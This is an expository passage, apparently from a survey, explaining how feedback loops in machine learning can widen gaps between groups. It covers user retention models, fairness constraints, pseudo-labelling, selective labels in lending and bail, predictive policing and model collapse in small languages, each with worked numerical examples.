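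The right side describes the users. In each round, a fraction $1-\nu(R)$ of them leave, and at a fixed point an equal number of newcomers replace them. High turnover makes the equal state more stable because the newcomers arrive in equal numbers. The term $-\nu'(R)$ is the rate at which retention falls as loss rises, and a high rate makes the equal state less stable.

In the thermostat example, the slopes are 2 and $-2$ and the curvature is 2, so the left side is 4. The right side is about 3.4, and the equal state is therefore unstable. (The paper prints the curvature as ½, which is actually its inverse, but the result of 4 is correct.)

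If one model is the best possible for every group, all the slopes are zero, and so is the left side. The instability therefore requires a conflict between groups, which may be weaker in larger models. The test also assumes unlimited data from each group, so it accounts for the small group's low weight in the average but not for its shortage of examples.

For the thermostat, the equal state is unstable if a 1 percent rise in loss increases the rate at which users leave by more than half a percent, which someone could try to measure. With $e^{-R}$ the increase is 0.58 percent, just above the threshold. The number of users who leave matters less than how strongly their leaving depends on the errors they experience.

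If the retention function is instead $e^{-cR}$, a larger $c$ means users are less patient, and each round multiplies a small imbalance by $e^{-c}(1+2c)$.

| $c$ | Users who stay at a loss of 1 | Growth of a small imbalance per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | × 1.21 |
| 1 | 37% | × 1.10 |
| 1.3 | 27% | × 0.98 |
| 2 | 14% | × 0.68 |

The imbalance stops growing once $c$ exceeds about 1.26. At that point, so many users leave in every round that each group consists mainly of newcomers, and few people stay long enough to carry an imbalance forward. Users' impatience therefore makes the equal state more stable, but the system is failing to keep either group.

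An equal split between two groups can be stable against small disturbances but not large ones. At $c=1.3$, a split of 55 to 45 moves back towards equality, while a split beyond roughly 61 to 39 keeps widening. The same product could therefore be harmless when two groups start near parity but harmful when they start far apart. The Matthew effect concerns groups that start far apart, so a test at the equal state can be too reassuring.

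Other losses can be worse. Under absolute distance, $\theta$ follows the majority. If the groups start equal at $1.58b$ each and retention is $e^{-R}$, one extra member of A would give A 68 percent of the users in the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues note that no retention function can make the equal state stable with this loss.

### A simulated classifier

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that sorts points into two classes with a straight line. Two groups started with 1,000 users each, and each gained 1,000 new users per round. A user's chance of leaving equalled the classifier's error rate on that user's group. A single line could classify both groups accurately, but the line that worked best for either group was right only half the time on the other.

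When the classifiers were trained to minimise average loss, accuracy was at first high and similar for both groups. Random fluctuations then left one group with slightly fewer users, and the next classifiers favoured the larger group. In most of the ten runs, the shrinking group lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds, and in the paper's illustration it supplied almost no data after 500. The same simulation stayed stable with distributionally robust optimisation, a method that gives extra weight to high losses.

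"Almost no data" must refer to the group's share of the data. Under the paper's rule, a group with 50 percent accuracy and 1,000 newcomers a round levels off at 2,000 users, while a group with 99 percent accuracy and the same number of newcomers can grow to 100,000.

The simulation shows that a split can happen even when the groups start under equal conditions. It is weak evidence of how often splits happen, because the researchers built the conflict between the groups into the data. It also doesn't specify how long a round lasts. Three hundred rounds take less than a year if developers retrain daily and 25 years if they retrain monthly, and over 25 years they would probably change much else about the system.

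### Groups that disappear altogether

Assuming a steady supply of newcomers is optimistic, since people may hear from friends that a product doesn't work for them. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) model a recommender system without this assumption. They divide users into a popular class and a niche class, and the system guesses each visitor's class from recorded features. A correct guess raises the rate at which that class visits, and a wrong guess lowers it, possibly to zero. They assume the system learns much faster than users change their habits.

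The two classes provably cannot both disappear, but one of them does when the popular class's share of potential users passes a threshold. In the baseline simulation the threshold was 0.35, so a class can drive out another without being a majority. The niche class stopped visiting when the popular class made up half of potential users, and both stayed when the popular class made up a quarter. If the features of the two classes are different enough, both stay whatever their shares.

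The threshold also moves as users arrive and leave. In one run, the popular class had a share of 0.5 and the threshold began at 0.532, so both classes visited more and more often. The threshold then fell to 0.49, and the niche class began to leave. So early growth in every group is weak evidence that a system is safe for all of them.

This model also differs from the previous one in that a class visits less often only if the system misjudges more than half of its members, so moderately worse service drives nobody away. Shashidhar and colleagues fitted the model to about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform and found that the data met the model's conditions for losing the niche class. Close to half of the users with mainly niche tastes had stopped using the platform for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those with mainly popular tastes. That difference fits the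 model, but niche listeners might have left for other reasons, such as a limited catalogue.

### When a gap keeps growing

The results so far concern particular examples. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) looked for general conditions under which a gap between two groups grows in every round. They used the same rule for group sizes but also let developers treat the groups differently, for instance by setting a separate cut-off score for each.

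The main condition is that whenever one group's share rises, retraining increases retention in that group and reduces it in the other. Suppose this holds, the system is growing, and the groups start in the same proportions as their newcomers. Then the group that starts with lower retention loses share in every later round, and the difference in retention keeps widening.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition holds whenever developers minimise the average loss over all users and people leave because of that same loss, as long as a change in shares alters the losses. This is because developers who were unwilling to accept a higher loss for A in return for a lower one for B will be even less willing once A counts for more in the average.

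A gap that grows in every round may still approach a limit. In the long run, with fixed distributions, the ratio of the two groups is

$$\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_B} \to \frac{b_A}{b_B}\cdot\frac{1-\nu_B}{1-\nu_A}$$

where $\nu_A$ and $\nu_B$ are the final retention rates. If equal numbers join each group, 5 percent of A leave in each round and 20 percent of B do, A ends up four times as large. B's share approaches zero only if A stops losing members altogether, as it does in the thermostat example.

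A group that starts with more data can still lose share. In one of their simulations on artificial data, a group with three times as many newcomers as the other still shrank to a small share of users because the other group was easier to classify. Departures amplify differences in error, whatever caused those differences. They produce a Matthew effect only when the model is less accurate for the group with less data, which is common, but the medical imaging results showed that it is not always the case.

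### How fairness constraints can make it worse

Developers who notice unequal treatment may add a fairness constraint, which requires some statistic to be the same for both groups. They then choose the model with the lowest average loss among those that satisfy the constraint. Zhang and colleagues studied four such constraints in systems that accept everyone whose score is above a cut-off.

| Constraint | What must be equal | Effect when errors drive people away |
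|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off | The score needed for acceptance | The gap grows |
| Statistical parity | The share of each group accepted | The gap grows |
| Equal opportunity | The share of unqualified people accepted by mistake | The gap grows |
| Equal loss | The average error | The groups keep the proportions of their newcomers |

The first three constraints can do harm because they link the two groups. With separate cut-offs and no constraint, each group would get the cut-off that suits it best, regardless of its size. Suppose the best cut-offs are 50 for A and 60 for B. Requiring the same cut-off for both forces a compromise. As B's members leave, the compromise moves towards 50, which serves B's remaining members even worse. The other two constraints allow different cut-offs but tie them together, so raising one raises the other.

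This comparison depends on what developers would otherwise do. A speech recogniser that doesn't know which group a speaker belongs to already applies one model to everyone, so the same-cut-off case is its default rather than an intervention.

High loss makes people leave, so equalising loss makes both groups shrink at the same rate and keeps their shares of the users constant. However, developers may only be able to equalise loss by serving the group that is easier to classify worse, until its loss is as high as the harder group's. The easier group then loses members faster than it had to.

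The gap can also grow faster if decisions change who is in each group, not only how many. Qualified people may leave a group after repeated rejections, or they may work to raise their scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that under the first three constraints, either response can make the gap grow faster if people change slowly compared with the shares and the cut-offs.

They conclude that developers should choose a constraint to match the reasons people leave. When one type of error drove departures in their simulations, the constraint that equalised that type of error across groups best preserved the groups' original proportions. When qualified and unqualified people each reacted to the errors that affected them, none of the four constraints preserved those proportions. Developers seldom know enough about why users leave to choose well. The researchers also trained classifiers on census records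 to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, but the records don't show anyone leaving a system, so they again had to supply their own rule for who leaves.

In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, Williams and Kolter (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about fairness constraints. In their lending model, nobody leaves, and a group's average chance of repaying a loan rises or falls depending on how many of its members get loans and repay them. A lender who maximises long-run profit from each group separately can produce what they call a Matthew effect. In their example, groups that start with an average repayment probability of at least 0.76 rise to 0.976, and groups that start lower end at 0.617. A lender who considers only the next round's profit uses the same cut-off for both groups, and the groups then converge.

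Within limits on the interest rate, any of the fairness constraints Williams and Kolter consider also makes the groups converge, because none allows a stricter cut-off for the poorer group. The two sets of results are compatible, since a constraint that helps when decisions change people's prospects may hurt when decisions change who stays. However, if the lender estimates repayment less accurately for one group than for the other, Williams and Kolter find that the groups converge only in trivial cases, even with a fairness constraint, which fits the second premise.

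### Rival services

The retention model drops people who leave, but in practice they may switch to a competitor, whose data then improve. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) studied this switching in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, where several services each retrain on their own users and groups of users gradually move to whichever service makes fewer errors for them.

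They prove that the average loss over all users and services never rises. It falls whenever users move to a service that works better for them and whenever a service retrains to fit its own users better. In a stable outcome, each group uses a single service, except in fragile cases where services tie.

With two thermostats, the conflict from the earlier example disappears. If one service starts at $-0.1$ and the other at $+0.1$, members of A find the first slightly better and members of B the second. Retraining then moves the services apart until they reach $-1$ and $+1$, and everyone has a loss of zero. This is the same feedback that ruined one group's service when there was only one provider.

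This depends on having enough services. Dean and colleagues describe a case with three groups and two services. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose two groups, each with 45 percent of users, are at 0 and 1, and a third, with 10 percent, is at 5. In the best stable outcome, the two large groups share a service and the small group has its own, so its loss is zero. In another stable outcome, the small group shares a service with the group at 1. That service settles at about 1.73, and the small group has a loss of 10.7. Neither large group could lower its loss by switching services, and neither service could lower its loss by changing. Which outcome occurs depends on where the services start.

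Adding more competing services also doesn't help every group. When they did this in a simulation of 50 groups, the average loss fell, but some groups ended up with higher losses than before. Their theorem is also about average loss, and they show that even the lowest possible average can leave a small enough group with an arbitrarily high loss.

### Other reasons to leave, and older data

Retention in these models depends mainly on errors. Real users also leave because they change jobs or buy a different phone, and some stay with a bad product because their employer requires it. Departures unrelated to errors weaken the loop if they affect all groups alike, because they make the rate of leaving less sensitive to error. In the thermostat example with retention $e^{-R}$, the equal state is only narrowly unstable, and it would become stable if just over 14 percent of departures had nothing to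 do with the model.

Error rates also may not predict which users leave. Zhang and colleagues note that loan applicants may react to being turned down, whether or not the decision was accurate. A lender could then lose a group even if its predictions for that group are excellent.

The last assumption is that developers train each model only on current users. This affects how accurately the model learns about a group, as well as how much weight the group gets in training. Zhang and colleagues compared a system that always made the best possible decisions for the current mix of users with one that had to learn from the users who remained. The two user groups had the same number of potential newcomers, and errors discouraged people from joining as well as from staying. The gap grew larger in the system that had to learn, because it also had too few examples from the shrinking group. Hashimoto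 and colleagues' stability test assumes unlimited data, so their retention model may understate the problem for very small groups.

But developers often keep old data, which slows the loop considerably. Suppose they train the thermostat on the records of every past round, weighted equally. A small imbalance still grows under the same condition, but more slowly, because each new round makes up a smaller share of the data. With retention $e^{-R}$, an imbalance that exists after 10 rounds doubles by about round 700, instead of round 17.

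Including a fixed set of balanced data in every round of training can reverse the growth. In the same example, small imbalances would shrink if that set had just over 14 percent of the weight in each round. With more patient users, at $c=0.5$, it would need about 35 percent.

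## How a model's errors enter the labels of the next training set

A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as the transcript of an audio clip. An earlier model's mistakes can pass to the next model when the earlier model produced the labels or influenced whether anyone recorded them. A group for which the earlier model made more mistakes then has worse data, even if it has as many users as before.

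### Pseudo-labels

Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often have much more unlabelled data than labelled data. In semi-supervised learning they train on both, usually by using a model's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, in place of the missing labels. According to OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3* model card, the company trained that speech recogniser on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours that the previous version, large-v2, had labelled. The new version made 10 to 20 percent fewer errors across a wide variety of languages. A model trained largely on pseudo-labels can therefore outperform the model that produced them, although an improvement across languages doesn't guarantee one for every accent within them.

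Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, analysed how the gains divide between groups. In their simplified version, developers train a first model on $N_L$ labelled examples. This model labels another $N_U$ examples, and the developers train a second model on all $N=N_L+N_U$ as if every label were correct. For any one group, the second model's error $R$ then has an upper limit that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

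$$R \;\le\; \eta\,\frac{N_U}{N} \;+\; s \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the first model's error rate on that group, so the first term is the share of wrong labels in the combined data. The term $s$ measures how vague the pseudo-labels are and is zero if each one is a single definite answer. The last term is the error due to learning from a limited sample. Without pseudo-labels, the first term would be zero, but the last would use $N_L$, which is much smaller than $N$.

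Suppose a group has 1,000 labelled examples and 9,000 unlabelled ones, and $\delta$ is 0.05. Pseudo-labels reduce the last term by 6.4 percentage points, from 9.4 to 3.0, but the wrong labels add $0.9\eta$. The limit improves only if the first model is wrong on fewer than about 7 percent of the group's examples. At an error rate of 5 percent, the limit improves by about 2 points, and at 20 percent it worsens by almost 12.

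The second model may do better than the upper limit. But Zhu and colleagues also prove that when every input has one true answer, a second model that reproduces the pseudo-labels almost perfectly also reproduces nearly all of their errors. They describe the two-step version as a worst case because popular methods revise the pseudo-labels throughout training and so can correct early mistakes.

To measure who gains, they define a benefit ratio for each group:

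$$\mathrm{BR} = \frac{a_{\text{semi}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}$$

"Baseline" is the group's accuracy when developers train only on the labelled examples, "semi" is its accuracy after they add pseudo-labels, and "ideal" is its accuracy if all the data had true labels. The ratio is the change from baseline to semi divided by the change from baseline to ideal. A group that goes from 60 to 75 percent and could have reached 90 has a ratio of 0.5. A group that falls from 40 to 35 percent when it could have reached 80 has a ratio of −0.125.

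Zhu and colleagues first treated each class of picture as a group. They labelled 25 pictures per class in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and used a method called MixMatch. Accuracy on cars started high and kept improving, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. When they labelled 25 pictures in each of five classes and 12 in each of the other five, accuracy on dogs fell. When they used 20 and 10 labels instead, two classes lost accuracy under MixMatch and four did under another method, UDA.

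Such losses were not typical. Some classes that started below 30 percent accuracy gained from pseudo-labels, and Zhu and colleagues found that classes with low initial accuracy did not always lose accuracy when there were more labels and a more even split. More often, classes with high initial accuracy got more of the possible benefit, even when all classes were the same size. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, raising the number of labelled pictures per class from 5 to 40 increased average accuracy from 53 to 75 percent and cut its standard deviation across classes from 32 to 17 points.

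They also used Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Each group contains comments that mention the same racial identity and have the same label. For example, toxic comments that mention white people form one group, whoever wrote them.

| Data | Labelled comments | Standard deviation of benefit ratios (%) | Groups with a negative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 400 | 19.28 | White (toxic), Black (non-toxic), Latin (non-toxic) |
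| Labelled data balanced | 400 | 17.29 | Black (non-toxic), Latin (non-toxic) |
| All data balanced | 400 | 15.29 | White (non-toxic) |
| All data balanced | 800 | 7.64 | None |

Balancing the groups and doubling the labelled data made the ratios much more alike, but their average rose only from about 12 to 15 percent, so pseudo-labels still provided a small part of the benefit that true labels would have. In practice, developers also couldn't balance the unlabelled comments without knowing which ones were toxic.

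The "poor" group in these experiments need not be socially disadvantaged or short of data. Toxic comments mentioning white people were the largest racial group in the unbalanced collection, with 3,254 comments, but had a ratio of −9.57 percent. The smallest group, toxic comments mentioning Latin people, had 282 comments and a ratio of 28.21 percent. The first model's accuracy on a group determines the quality of that group's pseudo-labels, and that accuracy depends on more than the amount of data. The individual ratios are also uncertain because only a tenth of the comments went into the test set, which would leave about 28 toxic comments mentioning Latin people.

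Unlabelled data can also narrow differences between groups. In *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020), adding a fairness constraint to semi-supervised training improved the trade-off between accuracy and discrimination. The method assumes that labelled and unlabelled data have similar distributions. That assumption is least safe for a group with few labelled examples, because those examples may not be typical of the group.

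### Training on a model's own answers

A similar loop can occur even if developers discard every wrong answer. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) studies models that solve math problems with pictures. In each of five rounds, a model attempted every problem several times, and the researchers kept the attempts with correct final answers as training data for the next round. The original problems covered five levels of difficulty fairly evenly, but the easiest level supplied 51.1 percent of the retained attempts and the hardest almost none.

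Here the Matthew effect disadvantaged difficult problems rather than people. Over the rounds, problems that the model always solved took up a growing share of the data, and those it solved a quarter of the time took up a shrinking share. The model's answers to the hardest problems, which had at first needed the longest reasoning, became 56.5 percent shorter. Several ways of rebalancing the data improved on the ordinary procedure by an average of 3.86 points. The ordinary procedure still raised one model's accuracy on the main test from 24 to 43 percent, so the imbalance limited the improvement but did not reverse it.

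A model without an answer key can train on whichever of its own answers occurs most often. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes how this rewards the model for giving consistent answers even when they are wrong, which can make performance collapse. When the researchers collected the majority answers once from the starting model and kept them fixed, training remained stable and reached comparable performance. The fixed labels still contain the starting model's errors, but errors the model makes later in training can't enter them.

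### Output that people accept and post

Users can supply pseudo-labels without meaning to. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a photo-tagging model. Some people write their own tags, and others accept the model's tags and post the photos online, where developers collect them to train the next version. Hospital records could change in the same way if doctors wrote down a model's suggestions. Google researchers began watermarking their translation system's output because they worried that the system would learn from its own published translations.

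In the formal version, developers start with examples labelled by people. In each round, they add $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model, and retrain on everything collected so far. The photos always come from the same distribution, so only the labels can drift. Taori and Hashimoto track a bias statistic, such as the share of cooking photos tagged as showing a woman. Bias amplification is the difference between this statistic in the model's predictions and in the original human-labelled data.

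Suppose two thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photos are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. The most accurate model tags everyone as a nurse and is right 67 percent of the time. If it supplies 80 percent of the new labels and the rest are correct, about 93 percent of all the new labels will be "nurse". A model that tagged a random two thirds of the photos as nurses and the rest as doctors would be right only 56 percent of the time, but it would preserve the original proportions.

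Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if it produces models whose outputs have nearly the same bias as their training data, whatever the labels in those data are. Let $\delta$ now be the largest expected difference between the two biases. They prove that if this difference doesn't increase as the dataset grows, amplification never exceeds $\frac{m+k}{m}\delta$ after any number of rounds.

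A simplified calculation gives the reason. In the long run, models supply a fraction $k/(m+k)$ of the labels. If their outputs differ from the human data by $x$, the training data differ by about that fraction of $x$, and the next model adds at most $\delta$. The largest difference that can sustain itself therefore satisfies

$$x = \frac{k}{m+k}\,x + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

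The limit on drift is twice the calibration error if people supply half of the new labels, and five times that error if they supply a fifth. Calibration keeps the drift in each round small, and the human labels counteract it. With no new human labels, this calculation gives no limit.

In Taori and Hashimoto's first experiment, half of the pictures in a synthetic version of CIFAR showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80 percent of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Overall accuracy improved because the dataset had grown tenfold. The classifier always gave its most likely answer, as in the nurse example, but it remained stable. They suggest this is because classifiers that fit their training data exactly tend to reproduce its label proportions when they are uncertain.

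The second experiment used photos of activities in which women are overrepresented. About 70 percent of the people in the human labels were women, but the first model already predicted women 90 percent of the time. After 16 rounds, that share rose to 97 percent when the model supplied 80 percent of the new labels, and to 95 percent when it supplied half. In activities with mostly men, the model came to predict men more often. The theoretical limit on amplification was too loose to be useful here, because it was five times the calibration error of 20 points, or 100 points. The first model accounted for 20 of the eventual 27 points of amplification, so most of it occurred before any feedback.

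Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences. The model itself generated 80 percent of the new completions used for training. In one version, it drew each word at random from the more likely candidates. In another, it used beam search, which looks for the most probable completion. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. After 13 rounds, the average count had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with random draws and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

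Bias amplification was not always harmful. The original text was toxic 23 percent of the time, and the first models' completions were toxic 14.5 percent of the time. Toxicity stayed at that level with random sampling but fell to 11.5 percent with beam search, which made the output less like the human data but arguably better for readers.

Training the beam-search model five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data, reduced the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, from 32 to 599. The experiment supports the paper's explanation of what causes drift, but few developers would accept such a large rise in perplexity.

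In these experiments, the share of human labels is constant and the same for everyone, but differences in that share between groups matter for a Matthew effect. Badly served users might add more human labels by correcting the model's mistakes, or they might find so many mistakes that they stop correcting them. If calibration error is equal, the limit on amplification is ten times as high for a group that corrects or writes one transcript in twenty as for a group that corrects or writes one in two.

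### Outcomes that nobody records

A lender that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates this problem with bail. A court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the recorded outcomes are not a random sample. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that a judge may set a bail amount, which the defendant may or may not pay. Whose outcomes are recorded may therefore depend partly on who has money.

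Medical researchers have long called a version of this problem verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, estimates of how well a test works can be wrong if only some patients go on to have the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with selective labels, including child welfare, hiring, content moderation and wildlife conservation. One remedy is to fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, the "pseudo-labels" of that paper's title, which overlaps with the earlier loop.

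Selective labels can turn a small sample into a lasting disadvantage. Suppose a lender lends to a group only if no more than 10 percent of the group's past loans defaulted, and the group's true default rate is 5 percent. After 20 loans, there is about a 1 in 13 chance that three or more have defaulted. If that happens, the lender stops lending, collects no further records and keeps its mistaken estimate. With 2,000 past loans, a mistake of this size would be almost impossible. If chance makes a group look safer than it is, the lender keeps lending and soon discovers the error. So only overestimates of risk last, and they are most likely for groups with little data.

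This mechanism depends on a strict cut-off. A lender that occasionally approved someone below it would eventually learn the true rate. Measurement noise helped the less interested group in a similar way in the recommendation platform that Pagan and colleagues simulated.

Correcting for the missing outcomes is difficult. A standard method gives extra weight to recorded cases that resemble the missing ones, but it works only if such cases exist. If a lender refuses everyone with a certain kind of credit history, there are no repayment records to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. It proposes an alternative that uses cases on which experts consistently agree. This could help when the experts are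 right, but if they share a mistaken view of some group, the method would add that mistake to the training data.

Decision-makers often know things that the data leave out, such as how a defendant behaved in court. When they do, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can establish only a range for a model's accuracy and fairness, unless it makes stronger assumptions. The same missing data can therefore limit both the model and its evaluation. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem as evaluating a new system with data collected under the one it is meant to replace.

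### Thin credit files

A refusal also keeps the applicant from building a repayment history with that loan. Someone who has had few loans or credit cards has a thin credit file, which contains little information for predicting repayment. The next lender may then be less certain about whether the applicant will repay, and refuse again. This can happen even if the scoring model isn't retrained, because the applicant's data lacks the history that the first loan would have added.

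Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied thin files in *How Costly is Noise?*, using the credit reports of 50 million Americans. They measured how well a widely used credit score distinguished mortgage applicants who later defaulted from those who didn't. The score's ranking accuracy, by a standard measure, was 7 to 9 percent lower for minority or low-income applicants. Since rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, the researchers used those applicants' records on other debts, such as car loans.

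Blattner and Nelson then trained separate models for each group and, in another test, gave disadvantaged groups more weight in a shared model. Neither change meaningfully reduced the gap, even with hundreds of items from each credit report. About half the gap came from differences in the credit files, including how many loans they covered, how far back they went and whether they contained past defaults. The rest was concentrated among people with no past defaults, and the researchers found signs that default was inherently harder to predict for some groups. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the scores were especially unreliable for people whose thin files contained one or two blemishes.

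Inaccurate scores can lead lenders to refuse people who would have been good borrowers. Using a model of the mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would reduce the gaps in approval rates by up to half. They suggest the name "credit score hysteresis" for the process by which unequal access to credit now produces unequal credit records later. Their estimates are better evidence that thin credit records lead to refusals than that refusals lead to thin records, because people can also have thin records for other reasons, for example because they are young or immigrated recently.

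The number of Americans without usable credit records has fallen. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) revised the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's often-cited estimate that 26 million adults had no credit record in 2010.

| Share of US adults | 2010, original estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
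| A record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| A credit score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

If refusals were leaving more and more people without records, these shares should have risen unless something offset the effect. But the figures aren't broken down by social group, and a person can have a score based on very little information.

*The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports an average credit score gap between white and Black Americans of 97 points at age 30 and 92 points at age 60. This fits the weakest of Merton's three claims, that an advantage persists, but not the claim that it widens. These scores are only indirect evidence about thin files, because a person with a long record of missed payments can have a low score and plenty of data.

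### When a district has too many records

Predictive policing also has selective labels, but there a poor district can be harmed by having too many records. Police software uses past incidents to recommend where officers should go. Officers then record incidents in the places they visit, which may lead the software to recommend more visits there. A loan benefits the borrower as well as creating a record, whereas the patrols that create a district's records can bring its residents more stops and arrests.

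*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing as an urn containing red balls for incidents recorded in district A and black balls for those recorded in district B. Each day, someone draws a ball at random to decide where to send the only officer, then returns it to the urn. If the officer finds an incident, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. If the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each gets in the long run depends on chance and the starting records, so the officer's records never show that the rates are equal. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely.

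If the rates differ, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10 percent in district A and 11 percent in district B. This result holds in the limit of an infinitely long run, and the approach to it can be extremely slow. If we ignore chance, B's records grow in proportion to the 1.1th power of A's. If the districts start with equal records, A's records must grow nearly 60-fold before B has 60 percent of the total, and about 3.5 billion-fold before B has 90 percent.

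The drift can be faster when crime rates differ more and old records drop out. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with data from Oakland, California. One district started with 609 recorded incidents, 87 times as many as the 7 in a randomly chosen district, although its estimated daily drug use was only about 1.6 times as high. When the system used only incidents that officers discovered, nearly all patrols went to the first district within 1,000 simulated days. An allocation proportional to drug use would have sent 61 percent of patrols there.

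Reports from residents weaken this loop because people can call the police regardless of where officers patrol. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and both match the true rates, the paper's formula gives the first district about 66 percent of patrols in the long run, which is still too many but far from a runaway loop.

Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding some discovered incidents, in proportion to patrols. If 90 percent of patrols go to district A, the system drops 90 percent of the incidents that officers find there and 10 percent of those they find in district B. In the simulations this kept patrols close to the correct proportions, including when the researchers applied it to PredPol, an existing program. The correction works because every district keeps some chance of a patrol, whereas a lender may refuse an entire group. It also assumes that officers discover incidents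 at the true crime rate wherever they go, so it may fail if they look harder in some districts than in others.

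## Machine-generated text and languages with little data

Most of the loops described so far involve a model that labels examples people have made. A generative model can produce the examples itself. When people publish its text or images online, developers may collect them along with human work to train the next model. Model collapse is a loss of quality or diversity in models trained on the output of earlier models. It is relevant to the Matthew effect if it harms languages with little text sooner or more severely than others.

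### Why rare forms disappear first

Ilia Shumailov and co-authors introduced a simplified version of this process in 2023, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. Each model learns only how often each outcome, such as a word form, occurs in its training data. It then generates a new dataset of the same size by sampling from those frequencies, and the next model trains only on that dataset.

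Suppose a word form occurs once in the data. The next dataset will contain it once on average, but there is a 37 percent chance that it won't contain it. A form that drops out can't return, because no later model is trained on it. After ten generations, a form that began with one occurrence has an 84 percent chance of being gone. The chance is 18 percent for a form that began with ten occurrences and close to zero for one that began with 100.

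The risk depends on how many times a form occurs, not on its share of the language. A form that people use once per million words occurs a million times in a trillion words of text, but only ten times in 10 million words. A form this rare is therefore safe in a language with a lot of data but at risk in one with little.

Limited samples are only one cause of collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists two others: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best fit. Many systems are also biased toward likely words when they generate text. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, describes earlier experiments in which translation systems usually rendered the English "president" as the masculine French *président*. When the researchers trained systems repeatedly on such output, the feminine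 plural *présidentes* vanished. Rare forms can therefore disappear even in a language with plenty of text, such as French.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

In Shumailov's model, each generation's output replaces all earlier data. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the text already on the internet remains there after a model is trained. Generated text accumulates alongside human text, and developers can train on both.

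A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each model learns a single average from its data and generates $n$ new examples around that average, starting from $n$ human examples. Let $E_1$ be the first model's expected squared error. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a random error of the same size, and the hundredth model has an expected squared error of $100E_1$. If developers keep everything, the hundredth batch makes up only a hundredth of the data and can move the average by only a hundredth as much. The errors then add up to

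$$E_T = E_1\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{T^2}\right) < 1.65\,E_1$$

provided the examples stay equally spread out. The error has a limit even though the human share of the data falls towards zero. Schaeffer and colleagues cite experiments and proofs with the same pattern, in which average loss grows without limit when data are replaced but not when they accumulate.

The calculation assumes random errors, which partly cancel out. But a model that always favours common forms makes errors in one direction, which is why calibration mattered for the stability of labels. If every batch differs from its model's average by a fixed amount in the same direction, the hundredth model is off by 99 times that amount under replacement and by about four times that amount under accumulation, where the error keeps growing, though very slowly.

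Average loss can also stay low while rare forms become rarer. If each of ten rounds adds as much model-generated text as people originally wrote, a form that the models never produce stays in the growing dataset, but its share falls to an eleventh of what it was. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no research linking the loss of rare data to whether data accumulate.

The source of the generated text also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from each other and finds that collapse depends on whether a model receives data, directly or through others, from an unstable source. A model trained entirely on another model's output can remain stable if the other model learns only from stable data. A small language could therefore benefit from generated text if the model producing it was trained on enough human writing.

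### The same amount of text in a large and a small language

The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when 100 million generated words enter the corpora of three languages.

| Language | Human words | Generated words | Generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 trillion | 100 million | 0.01% |
| Medium | 1 billion | 100 million | 9% |
| Small | 10 million | 100 million | 91% |

Training a model to minimize average loss on the small language's corpus would give generated text ten times the weight of human text. The language's speakers would have to supply another 90 million words, nine times as much as they have ever put online, to reduce the generated share to half.

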